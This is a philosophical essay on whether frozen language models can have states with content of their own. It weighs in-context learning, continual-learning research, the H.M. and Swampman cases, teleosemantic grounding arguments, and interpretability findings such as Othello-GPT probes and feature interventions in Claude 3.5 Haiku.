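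A frozen model can adapt to examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. If a user invents three nouns and gives an odd plural for each, the model can often form the plural of a fourth. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that in-context learning can be mathematically the same as training.

For example, suppose the task is to predict the output for 3 from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each giving an input and its correct output. One way is to train a model with a single weight, *w*, that predicts *w* times the input. The error to reduce is half the mean squared error. The model starts with *w* at 0, so it first predicts 0 for both examples.

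As with the barber's app, each example's gradient is the error multiplied by the input. The average over the two examples is

½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = ½ × (−2 − 8) = −5.

With a step size of 0.4, the new weight is 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2. The trained model therefore predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

The other way is to leave all the weights unchanged and use linear attention, a simplified kind of attention. It compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying them, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each result by that example's output and adds the products, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Finally, it multiplies this sum by a fixed scaling factor, the step size divided by the number of examples, which gives 0.4 ÷ 2 × 30 = 6.

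The answers agree because both methods multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. Training combines the examples into the weight 2 and then multiplies by 3, whereas attention uses the 3 from the start. They would also agree if the step were too small to reach the right answer, and with a step size of 0.1, both predict 1.5.

The two methods still leave different things behind. After training, the examples are no longer needed, because the weight 2 contains the rule. Attention never stores 2 as a weight, so the examples have to stay in memory. Similarly, a shopkeeper can quote the right price by using a rule she has worked out or by looking through her old receipts every time, but only the second method requires her to keep the receipts.

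von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks on randomly generated problems of this kind to see what method they would arrive at. A network with one layer of linear attention ended up with weights that, after a simple rescaling, matched the ones the researchers had constructed by hand to perform a gradient step. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent, and a modified form of it described them well. The researchers expected their results to explain only a limited part of what happens in large language models.

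### How much of this applies to real language models

Ordinary attention turns its comparisons into weights that add up to one. With the same two examples and no other processing, it would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, so it could never reach 6. Other parts of a real network can make up for this, but the exact equality in the small case is no longer guaranteed.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt that they do. The hand-built solution would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of a model's weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA has far fewer zeros. The researchers also gave LLaMA eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and the order affected its in-context predictions. Order cannot affect an ordinary gradient step, which averages over all the examples.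 The researchers concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for real models. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) likewise describes the gradient-descent accounts as accounts of stylised models.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result, which does not assume that the network follows any particular learning rule. They showed only that, for a given token, the context affects a transformer layer in the same way as some change in the layer's weights would.

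Suppose attention passes the number 2 to a part of the network that multiplies it by a weight of 10. With some extra context, attention passes on 3 instead, so the result rises from 20 to 30. A weight of 15 would also have produced 30 without the extra context. In a real layer the numbers are long lists and the weight is a large table, but the same reasoning applies.

One can redescribe almost any change in what a layer receives as a change in what it does, so the equivalence between context and a weight change is less surprising than it sounds. Each equivalent weight change also holds for only one token. If attention passes on 4 for another token without the context and 5 with it, the matching weight is 12.5, not 15. Dherin and colleagues say that the computation with changed weights is "never performed on the hardware". But in small networks trained on number problems, they found that these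 imaginary weight changes closely resembled those that real training on the same examples would produce.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of current language models and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When the researchers removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, the model produced nearly the same probabilities at each step. But they had to calculate new weights for every token, which required first running the original model with the prompt.

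Developers can also turn the effect of a context into an actual change in the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, called context distillation, developers train a model to give the same answers without a prompt that it used to give with the prompt.

For the stored-state version of Fitch's argument, it should not matter much whether an event changes a weight or an activation, as long as the change governs later processing. The mathematics supports this, since the two kinds of change can have the same effect on the next answer. But it does not show that a frozen model has changed permanently, so a defender who insists on lasting change should ask how long the change lasts, whether it is in the weights or the activations.

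### Models that go on changing their weights

The main obstacle to letting a model learn while in use is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the model learned before. If a model has only one weight and has learned to double numbers, teaching it to triple them destroys its ability to double. Large networks have billions of weights, but each skill depends on many that also affect other skills. According to Transformer, brains reduce this problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the brain's outer layer changes more gradually.

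*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it. A program trains the model on these statements, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. When its answers improve, further training makes it more likely to write similar statements.

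Before this training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5 per cent, and adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7 per cent. Learning which statements help raised it further, to 47.0 per cent, slightly more than the model scored with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL comes closer than an ordinary chatbot to Fitch's picture of a cell that finds a response by trial and error and builds it into its own structure. But researchers supplied the questions and the correct answers, so the model did not set its own standard of success. Its performance on earlier passages also fell gradually, though it did not collapse, as Zweiger and colleagues gave it new ones.

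The researchers also used SEAL for test-time training, in which a program changes a model's weights to suit the problem it is working on. The problems were visual puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few solved examples. SEAL chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them, and 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before it was trained to make these choices. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the small model could solve them with the best settings. Weight changes of this kind are usually temporary, so they may last only a few minutes, while an agent's written notes may last for years.

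*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing different parts of a network at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, activations change with every token, but weights stay fixed after training. The paper's experimental model, Hope, adds parts that change at speeds in between, so that the faster parts can adapt to recent events while the slower ones preserve older knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope did better than a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. But IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart says in the article that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

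Results from 2026 also show only partial progress against forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model four sets of 500 facts, one after another, while limiting how far its weights could move. After the last set, the model's recall of the first had fallen to 31 per cent of its earlier level. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) had a model generate new examples from a few old ones and record its own answers to them. Their program then weakened any weight change that conflicted with those answers. In tests on five language models, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, but did not end it.

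### Does anything in wide use learn this way?

The clearest case is Cursor's coding assistant, Composer. According to the teaching site Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a system in March 2026 that trains Composer on users' reactions and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor says it uses real people because they are much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the model's commands. Lawfare reports that the company updates another model, Tab, several times a day.

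The service as a whole closes this loop. Composer suggests a change, a programmer accepts or rejects it, and that reaction helps to alter the weights that produce later suggestions. But between releases the weights of every running copy are frozen, and the company decides which reactions count as success. The delay alone does not seem to disqualify the service, since brains also do some of their learning later. Behrouz and colleagues describe how the brain strengthens and reorganises memories by replaying recent activity during sleep.

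S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while in use. Lawfare says that no AI lab has released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a brain does, and this still seems true in early October 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge, would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

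Companies freeze their models to keep behavior consistent as well as to prevent forgetting. Goodhart says that people trust a model partly because it behaves today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. So freezing is partly a choice, and another company could let its model keep learning without inventing a new kind of chip.

### The patient who could not form new memories

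Behrouz and colleagues compare frozen language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The best-known patient was Henry Molaison, known as H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with some nearby tissue, to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward, he could hold a conversation but soon forgot it had taken place.

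H.M. plainly had thoughts about things. When an examiner asked him the date in 1955, he said it was March 1953, and he gave his age as 27, although he was 29. These answers were wrong, so they had content. His beliefs were out of date because he had failed to keep up with the world, but they were still about the date and his age.

His brain was still plastic, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, despite having no memory of doing it before. His neurons must have gone on changing, and for skills of this kind, what he perceived of his actions could still change how he acted later. His case shows that a person can think without forming many new memories of facts and events, which is not enough to refute Fitch.

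The comparison also makes the frozen model look better than it should. H.M. retained new skills but not new facts, while an agent with a memory file may do nearly the reverse. It can look up the florist's address next month, but without retraining, it will get better at repairing forms only where its notes tell it what to do.

### A brain frozen for one second

We can imagine a brain without the plasticity that H.M. still had. Suppose a device keeps every synapse, dendrite and gene switch in a woman's brain from changing for one second, while her neurons continue to fire. During that second she looks at a dartboard and thinks it is crooked.

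It is very hard to believe that her thought was about nothing. Changes in a brain's form mostly affect what it does later, so her neurons would have fired almost as usual during that second. If the thought had lost its content, neither she nor anyone else could have noticed the difference.

Fitch can reply that the loop only has to operate over a longer period, so the woman's brain still counts as plastic during the pause because it will soon start changing again. This is sensible, but it leaves the boundary unclear. If a pause of a second is harmless, a minute presumably is too, and it is not obvious why her thoughts should stop being about anything after an hour or a week.

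A defender of the test could say the difference that matters is that her brain will resume changing by itself, while a frozen model will change only if a company decides to retrain it. That difference is real, but it concerns who controls the change. If the device stayed on until a technician came to switch it off, and he might or might not come, the woman's thought about the dartboard surely would not depend on his plans.

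### Swampman

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, imagined the opposite case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes, because he never learned his words from the things they are about.

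Fitch does not separate the condition that a loop must have shaped the system from the condition that the system must still be in one. Swampman meets only the second, because his neurons change as readily as anyone's but no past experience shaped them. The frozen woman has the right past but no plasticity for one second, so during that second she meets only the first.

| Case | Did a loop shape it? | Is it in a loop now? |
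|---|---|---|
| H.M. after surgery | Yes | Yes, for skills |
| Brain frozen for one second | Yes | No |
| Swampman on arrival | No | Yes, as soon as he acts |
| Frozen model giving one answer | Depends on its training | Hardly |
| Frozen model working as an agent | Depends on its training | Yes, through activations and notes |

Many people feel sure that Swampman thinks about the friends he greets. If he does, a past loop is unnecessary. But people who trust this feeling also have to decide whether he is thinking about the swamp in his first moment, when he looks at it but has not yet done anything. If he is, neither a past loop nor a present one is necessary, and Fitch's argument fails.

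### Past loop or present loop?

The best argument for requiring a past loop is that it explains error. Suppose the fish that learned to swim towards glowing specks because they were shrimp falls ill and can no longer learn. When an angler lowers a glowing lure, the fish still swims towards it. On Dretske's account, its inner state is wrong for the same reason it would have been before the illness, since the illness does not change how that state came to control the fish's swimming.

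Anyone who requires a past loop has to say that Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson formed by chance, is thinking of nothing when he greets Davidson's wife, even though his brain is doing just what Davidson's would have done. They can soften this by adding that he will acquire thoughts of his own as he deals with people. They can also say that our feelings about a coincidence that will never happen are weak evidence, which seems fair.

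The best argument for requiring a present loop is that the world must still be able to correct a thinker's mistakes. Suppose that all the shrimp die out and only lures remain. A fish that can still learn will eventually stop chasing specks, while one that cannot learn will chase them for the rest of its life. One might say that the second fish's state has become like the name of Mill Lane in a town whose mill closed long ago, because the name records a past connection but nobody uses it to find a mill.

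This argument explains why learning is valuable, but not why content should require it. The second fish is worse off because its state remains false, and a state without content could not be false. H.M.'s answer about the date supports this reading. A present loop helps a thinker correct its errors and acquire new things to think about, but a past loop may be enough to give it thoughts that can be wrong. The past condition therefore seems more plausible, as long as the state still performs its function, since a copy of a brain's wiring stored in a drawer would have the right history but no thoughts.

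The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2025 that consciousness requires continual learning. But his claim concerns experience, and it could be true even if intentional content requires only a past loop.

### Does a frozen model have the right past?

Whether the model meets the past condition depends on how it was trained. When a model learns to predict text, its errors change its weights, but its predictions do not change the text it sees next, so little of the feedback it gets comes from its effects on the world. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a similar distinction, between learning from observation and learning from action, in a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. The three researchers count text prediction as learning from observation, which they say is disconnected from action.

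Developers also train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards actions that lead to good results. A model might write some code, run it and receive the test results, which are then used to adjust its weights. This is a full loop of action and feedback, although the model acts mostly on files and tests. It could help explain why some of the model's states are about errors in a program, but it would be much less help in explaining how any could be about Paris. If Lockery and Stich are right that an animal can acquire content without feedback from its own actions, as their sea slug seems to, then a model might acquire content from text too.

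The chip that answers a user's question probably played no part in training the model. A company trains the weights on one set of machines and copies them to thousands of others. On the material version of Fitch's argument, the answering chip therefore has no relevant past. On the stored-state version, the history belongs to the weights, so copying them preserves it. Swampman got his structure by chance, but the new machine has these weights only because training produced them and they worked. If an engineer scanned a woman's brain and built an exact copy, the copy would also owe its structure to what she had learned. Someone who denies that Swampman has thoughts could consistently accept that the copied brain does.

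## Do functional accounts of content apply to language models?

A language model learns the word "Paris" from sentences that people wrote about the city. If this can make some of its internal states be about Paris regardless of how users interpret its answers, then Fitch is wrong that the states of a computer built from rigid chips mean only what people take them to mean. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty of learning meaning from words alone. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more words she doesn't know, so she can keep looking words up forever without learning what any of them is about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

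In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière raised the same problem for language models, which process lists of numbers called vectors instead of symbols. In the final version (2026), they argue that a model trained only on text can overcome the problem.

They first separate five things that people call grounding. In referential grounding, a system's internal state for dogs connects with actual dogs. In sensorimotor grounding, it connects with stored images of dogs or with the movements of patting one. In relational grounding, it connects with the states for other words, such as "pet" and "furry". In communicative grounding, two speakers adjust to each other until they use "dog" for the same animals. In epistemic grounding, a program looks the word up in a store of facts, as MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, checked a patient's symptoms against its rules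 about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation with another. A stored image of a dog does not help unless the image is already about dogs. This also counts against Harnad's own solution, which was to link symbols to sensory representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

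*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why referential grounding matters if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do decline to say whether models understand anything or have minds. But Fitch's conclusion is about whether a computer's states have content of their own. A state can be about something even in a creature that understands very little, such as the fish that learned to chase glowing shrimp.

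Their two conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that tie content to function. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long causal chain. It must also have a history of selection, by evolution or learning, that gave it the function of carrying this information.

### Is the meaning borrowed?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. People write that it is raining mostly when it is raining, and they describe Paris as they do partly because of what Paris is like. A model trained on their text therefore has an indirect causal connection to rain and to Paris.

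One objection is that the text was already meaningful to the people who wrote it. Durt, Froese and Fuchs give an example in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. They asked the language model GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, on whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been more anxious and had had intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads like a real participant's, although GPT-3 had not lived through the pandemic.

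They explain this by saying that human language is far more repetitive than people notice. They compare it to a glove shaped by the movements of many hands. When a model produces text, a machine is moving the empty glove, though readers seem to see a living hand in it. They also compare the output to a collage of phrases and patterns that people have used before. The output makes sense because readers supply the missing context from their own experience.

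This explains well how a model can describe anxiety without feeling any, but it is a weaker argument that nothing inside the model is about the virus. Durt and colleagues reject a sharp line between the form of language and its meaning, and they agree that patterns in a body of text reflect part of what the words mean. They deny that this amounts to sentience or understanding. A model could lack both and still have some state that carries information about the virus and has the function of doing so.

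People also get most of their words from others. Few readers have ever been near enriched uranium, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. They learned about it through a chain of people that goes back to those who handled the metal. The content of their thoughts came from others but, unlike a road sign's, it does not depend on anyone interpreting it, so a pupil would still have her belief about uranium if her teacher died.

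Someone who reads about uranium already knows from experience what metal feels like and what it is for something to be heavy, but a model trained only on text has no such experience. It depends completely on other people's contact with the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post, call a substantial difference from the biological case. Harnad would say that this difference is decisive, since some words have to connect with what the learner itself has sensed. But if a chain of testimony can connect a person with uranium, it is hard to see why each learner needs sensory experience of its own. The difference may affect how much a model can represent, or how well, without showing that it represents nothing.

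### How fine-tuning could give a state a function

The second condition is harder to meet, because a state can carry information without having the function of carrying it, as a tree ring does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the clearest source of such a function is fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its outputs.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4, and a rater prefers "Canberra". Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, compares each answer's new probability with its starting probability. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2 for "Sydney" and 0.8 for "Canberra", then "Canberra" has become 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 times as likely as before and "Sydney" 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3 as likely. The method is designed to increase the ratio of these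 two numbers, here 2 ÷ (1/3) = 6, while keeping the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

If raters judge by accuracy, the same thing happens with thousands of questions. Internal states that carry information about how things are tend to help the model give the preferred answers, so training strengthens these states and makes more use of them. On this account, the model has them because they carry that information, much as the fish's inner state came to control its swimming because it indicated shrimp. When one of these states leads to a wrong answer, it fails to perform its function, so the model can misrepresent things. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that occasional invented answers are compatible with grounding.

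But nothing in the calculation refers to Australia. The country affects it only through the rater's beliefs, which may be mistaken. Many people believe that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. If the raters share this belief, they will reward the model for repeating it. Fine-tuning may therefore give the model's states the function of tracking what raters believe rather than how things are.

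This is the difficulty about whether the fish's state represents a shrimp or merely a glow. The answer may depend on the kind of training. When raters look things up, their verdicts agree largely because of the facts, so it is reasonable to say that training selected states for tracking the facts. When raters simply approve of what sounds right, it is more accurate to say that training selected states for tracking what sounds right to them. Developers also use automatic checks, to which the objection mostly does not apply. If a program runs the model's code and tests whether the list comes out in alphabetical order, the reward depends on the list, whatever anyone believes about it.

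Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024. He finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and is not why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output is impressive and whether it has content of its own are separate questions. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system might have none.

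Their reply is fair, since small changes can bring new functions in biology too. Feathers probably evolved before flight and helped keep animals warm, and selection later favoured some of them for flying. But they acquired this function only because they affected flight. In the same way, fine-tuning gives a function only to states that affect the rated answers. If no rater asked about medieval Norway, the model's states concerning it would gain no function directly from fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of restriction, limiting their claim to subjects where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

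### Is predicting text the wrong function?

Before fine-tuning, developers train a language model only to predict the next token. One might conclude that the only function of its internal states is to predict text, in which case they could be about words but not the world.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a closely related inference the "redescription fallacy". The mistake is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, but eyes still have the function of seeing, and hearts of pumping blood. Similarly, a state inside a language model could have the function of tracking the world because doing so helps the model predict text.

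For example, suppose a story is set in a house with three rooms around a landing, and a cat moves clockwise or anticlockwise from one room to the next. After ten moves, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible stories but only three rooms where the cat can be. A network that has to predict the last word of "she found the cat in the" would need far less storage to track the cat's room than to memorise the ending of every story. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this creates pressure during training towards states that track what a text describes, since people can describe one situation in a vast number of ways.

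The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of the squares where the players had put their discs. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, but its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

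The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the position of the discs from Othello-GPT's activations. It got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they applied the same method to a network with random weights. But a probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner stress that to find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change a state and see what follows.

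Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. If Othello-GPT was using this record of the board, it should then have predicted the moves that were legal in the altered position. In 1,000 test cases, it mostly did. Judged by the altered position, its predictions contained an average of more than 2.5 errors without the change to the activations and about 0.1 with it. Half of the altered positions could never arise in a legal game, so the network could not have been recalling games from its training. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler record in the same network, in which each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move. When they flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" in this record, the predicted moves again changed to match.

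According to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen later trained seven language models on lists of moves, and all seven developed internal representations of the board. The Decoder also reports that models previously trained on ordinary text did not do consistently better, so the representations apparently came from the moves. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues also gave a model pictures of the board, which improved its predictions and made its internal representations more robust. So pictures seem helpful but not necessary for representing the board.

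These experiments are strong evidence that predicting text can produce a state that tracks something other than text and controls what the model does. They are weaker evidence about what the state refers to. If an Othello board were rotated 180 degrees while the square names stayed in place, every legal game would still be legal under the new names, so the lists of moves cannot determine whether "c4" names a particular square or the one opposite it across the board's center. People settle this by printing labels along the board's edge. Othello-GPT could learn how the squares relate to one another, but nothing in its training connected them to particular places on a physical board.

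Othello is also unusually orderly. Every list of moves in Li's training data followed the rules, so a network could predict them well by keeping an accurate record of the board. People's writing contains mistakes, and a network that predicts it has to predict the mistakes too. If most people who write about the subject online say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model will predict their text better by repeating the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière are tentative about this part of their argument, and claim only that prediction alone may ground some states in limited domains.

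### Changing a state that seems to be about Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same test to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained on ordinary language. They trained another network to break Haiku's activations down into millions of components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject.

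Researchers gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The sentence did not mention Texas, but features associated with Texas became active before the answer appeared. The researchers then suppressed those features and put in features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". When they put in features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". The rest of the processing evidently used the new features in the same way it had used the Texas features.

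The same study also examined false answers. Haiku has features that normally make it decline to answer questions about people. Other features, active for well-known names, suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku replied that it did not know. When they artificially activated the features for well-known names, it answered that he plays chess. They had produced a false answer by making the model process an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. The team reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

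Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), investigated how Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. Haiku receives text as tokens, not as a visible page, but its activations contain a running count of the characters in the current line. Interfering with this count disrupted Haiku's line breaks. The researchers could also make the count inaccurate with certain pairs of characters that programmers use as markers. So a state whose apparent function is to track line length can get the length wrong, although this function concerns only the text itself.

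Models that process images also make errors, sometimes reporting objects that are not in a picture or failing to pick out the most similar objects among distractions. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) investigate why this happens and compare these errors to limits on human perception, such as the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A wrong report alone does not amount to misrepresentation, because a jammed parking meter can also give a wrong reading. But if researchers can trace the report to an internal state that normally keeps track of objects, it is natural to call that state false.

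The Dallas experiment shows that Haiku uses the state roughly as one would use information about Texas. But the state might instead be about the word "Texas" or the way people write about the place, and swapping it for the California state could then have had the same effect. To choose between these descriptions, one has to return to training and ask why the model came to have the state. Interventions can identify which states matter and what they do, but not how they arose.

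Researchers also choose the labels for a model's features. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have "alien" content that does not correspond to human concepts, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike those that shaped us. A feature labeled "Texas" might respond to some mixture of places, accents and styles of cooking for which people have no word. Even if the label is wrong, the feature could still be about something, just as a mistranslated word still has a meaning.

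### Correct by whose standard?

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, thinks this whole approach leaves out something essential. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and has a purpose, and an Egyptologist may find the result meaningful, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness alone would not give a language model intrinsic meaning. The model would also need what he calls epistemic commitment, with beliefs that could be correct or incorrect "for the system itself".

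The example shows that consciousness and a purpose are not enough to make a person's marks meaningful to him, but not that models have no states with content. The copier does not know what the signs are about because nothing in his training connected them with anything beyond their shapes. The dispute is over whether a model's states have such a connection.

Krzanowski argues that language models maximise probabilities and never assess whether an answer is true. He observes that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, and concludes that fluent output comes from statistical patterns, not meaning. He is right about the nonsense, but if Li and colleagues had trained Othello-GPT on random lists of squares, there would have been no board to track and nothing in the training to make it develop a record of one. The same learning method can produce very different internal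 states from different training data, so the method alone does not show that a model has no states that track the world.

The phrase "for the system itself" could mean two things. It could mean that the standard of correctness comes from the system's own function. A diseased heart pumps badly by the standard of what hearts are for, even though it cannot judge its own performance. In this sense, a model's state can be incorrect even if the model never discovers the error. Krzanowski seems to want more, since he includes sensitivity to error and responsiveness to reasons in understanding. Present models have some of this. An agent that tests its own code and then repairs the fault is responding to error, and Haiku has features that normally stop it from answering about people it does not know. Taking responsibility for a belief is a further step, and there is little reason to think that models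 do so. But frogs and newborn babies do not either, so if content required it, their states would have no content.

Krzanowski allows that norms could arise from a sufficiently complex functional organisation, and says he is not trying to refute every functionalist theory. His disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière may therefore be partly about which question to answer, because they ask what it takes for a state to be about something, while he asks what it takes for a whole system to mean what it says.

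Commenting on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also adjust a machine's controller until its internal states guide the machine successfully. In both cases a person judges what counts as success, so Kryszak asked why a language model's states should have content of their own if the controller's have none.

One possible reply is that the developers, like the programmer of the dart-throwing robot, chose only the goal. Nobody at Anthropic decided which of Haiku's features would carry information about Texas. Someone who thinks that a goal chosen by others makes all of a system's content derived has to explain why the same is not true of a child who learns the capitals of Europe because her parents praise her for correct answers.

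### Content from inference

On some theories, a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in and does not need a history of selection. The word "and" is the clearest example. Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", understands nearly everything about "and". On this view, a language model would grasp a word if it drew the inferences the word permits and avoided those it forbids, across a wide range of unfamiliar cases.

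*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) describes a related view held by the linguist Christopher Manning. Manning thinks that understanding a word consists in having a rich network of connections between it and other words and facts, and that understanding comes in degrees. On this view, a model that connects "shehnai" with wind instruments, weddings and India understands the word to some extent even if it has never heard one played, and many people who have never heard one would understand it no better.

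By this standard, current models do well but unevenly. Millière and Buckner report that small changes in a task's wording sometimes make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that it was relying on familiar phrasing rather than on what the words imply. Such failures are a reason to deny that a model has grasped a particular concept, but not to deny that inference could give it any concepts at all.

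Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that inference may be enough to give meaning to words like "and", which do not name anything in the world. They deny that it is enough for "dog", because a network of relations can fit two sets of things equally well, as the rotated Othello board shows. Adding more words to the network does not always decide between them. Some supporters of the theory answer by including perception and action in a concept's role, so that the role of "dog" includes what makes someone say "there's a dog" and what she does next. This probably solves the problem, but a model that only reads and writes text would meet the wider condition poorly.

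### Content from successful prediction

Dennett proposed a different test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). A system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour, and it would be very hard to predict that behaviour as well any other way.

Suppose a tourist tells a chatbot that a museum is closed on Mondays and later asks for a plan for Monday. Someone who assumes that the chatbot believes this and wants to be helpful can predict that the plan will leave out the museum. They can do this without knowing the model's weights, and the prediction should hold whether the tourist writes in English or Portuguese. If such predictions keep succeeding in new situations, the chatbot has the belief by Dennett's test. The case for the belief is weaker if a slight rewording puts the museum back in the plan.

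Dennett's test is stricter than it may seem. People readily attribute minds to things, but to pass the test, the attribution must help us predict something new. Durt and colleagues cite a 1944 experiment in which people saw intentions in simple geometric shapes moving on a screen, and they mention Joseph Weizenbaum's surprise at how easily ELIZA, his simple 1960s chat program, gave an impression of understanding. Thinking that a triangle is angry does not help anyone predict how it would respond to an apology, because it would not respond.

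Role-play makes his test harder to apply. If a user asks a chatbot to speak as someone who believes that the Earth is flat, the best way to predict its next sentence is to attribute that belief to the character. We do the same with an actor, but we can also predict what she will do after the performance from her own belief that the Earth is round. With a chatbot, it is often less clear which behaviour belongs to the character and which to the chatbot itself. The test may still work for the many facts that the chatbot treats the same way whichever character it is playing.

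Dennett thinks that nobody has intrinsic intentionality, so a model that passed the test would have beliefs in the same sense as a person does, but not intrinsic intentionality. He also holds that the pattern that makes the predictions succeed exists whether or not anybody uses it, so on his view a tourist who attributes a belief to the chatbot does not create that belief.

### Does the material matter on any of these accounts?

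On Dennett's view, and on the view that inference alone determines content, it does not matter whether a system is made of neurons or transistors, or how it came to be as it is. A machine that behaved in the right ways, or connected its states in the right ways, would have states with content from its first moment.

Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree about the first moment. In their version of the Swampman story, engineers fill an untrained model with random weights that happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers on the same chips, but only the trained model's states would be grounded. The other model's states would begin to acquire content if developers trained it further, even briefly. They also imagine a model that has only learned to predict text but whose weights happen to match those of a fine-tuned model. Its states would have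 only whatever content learning to predict text can give.

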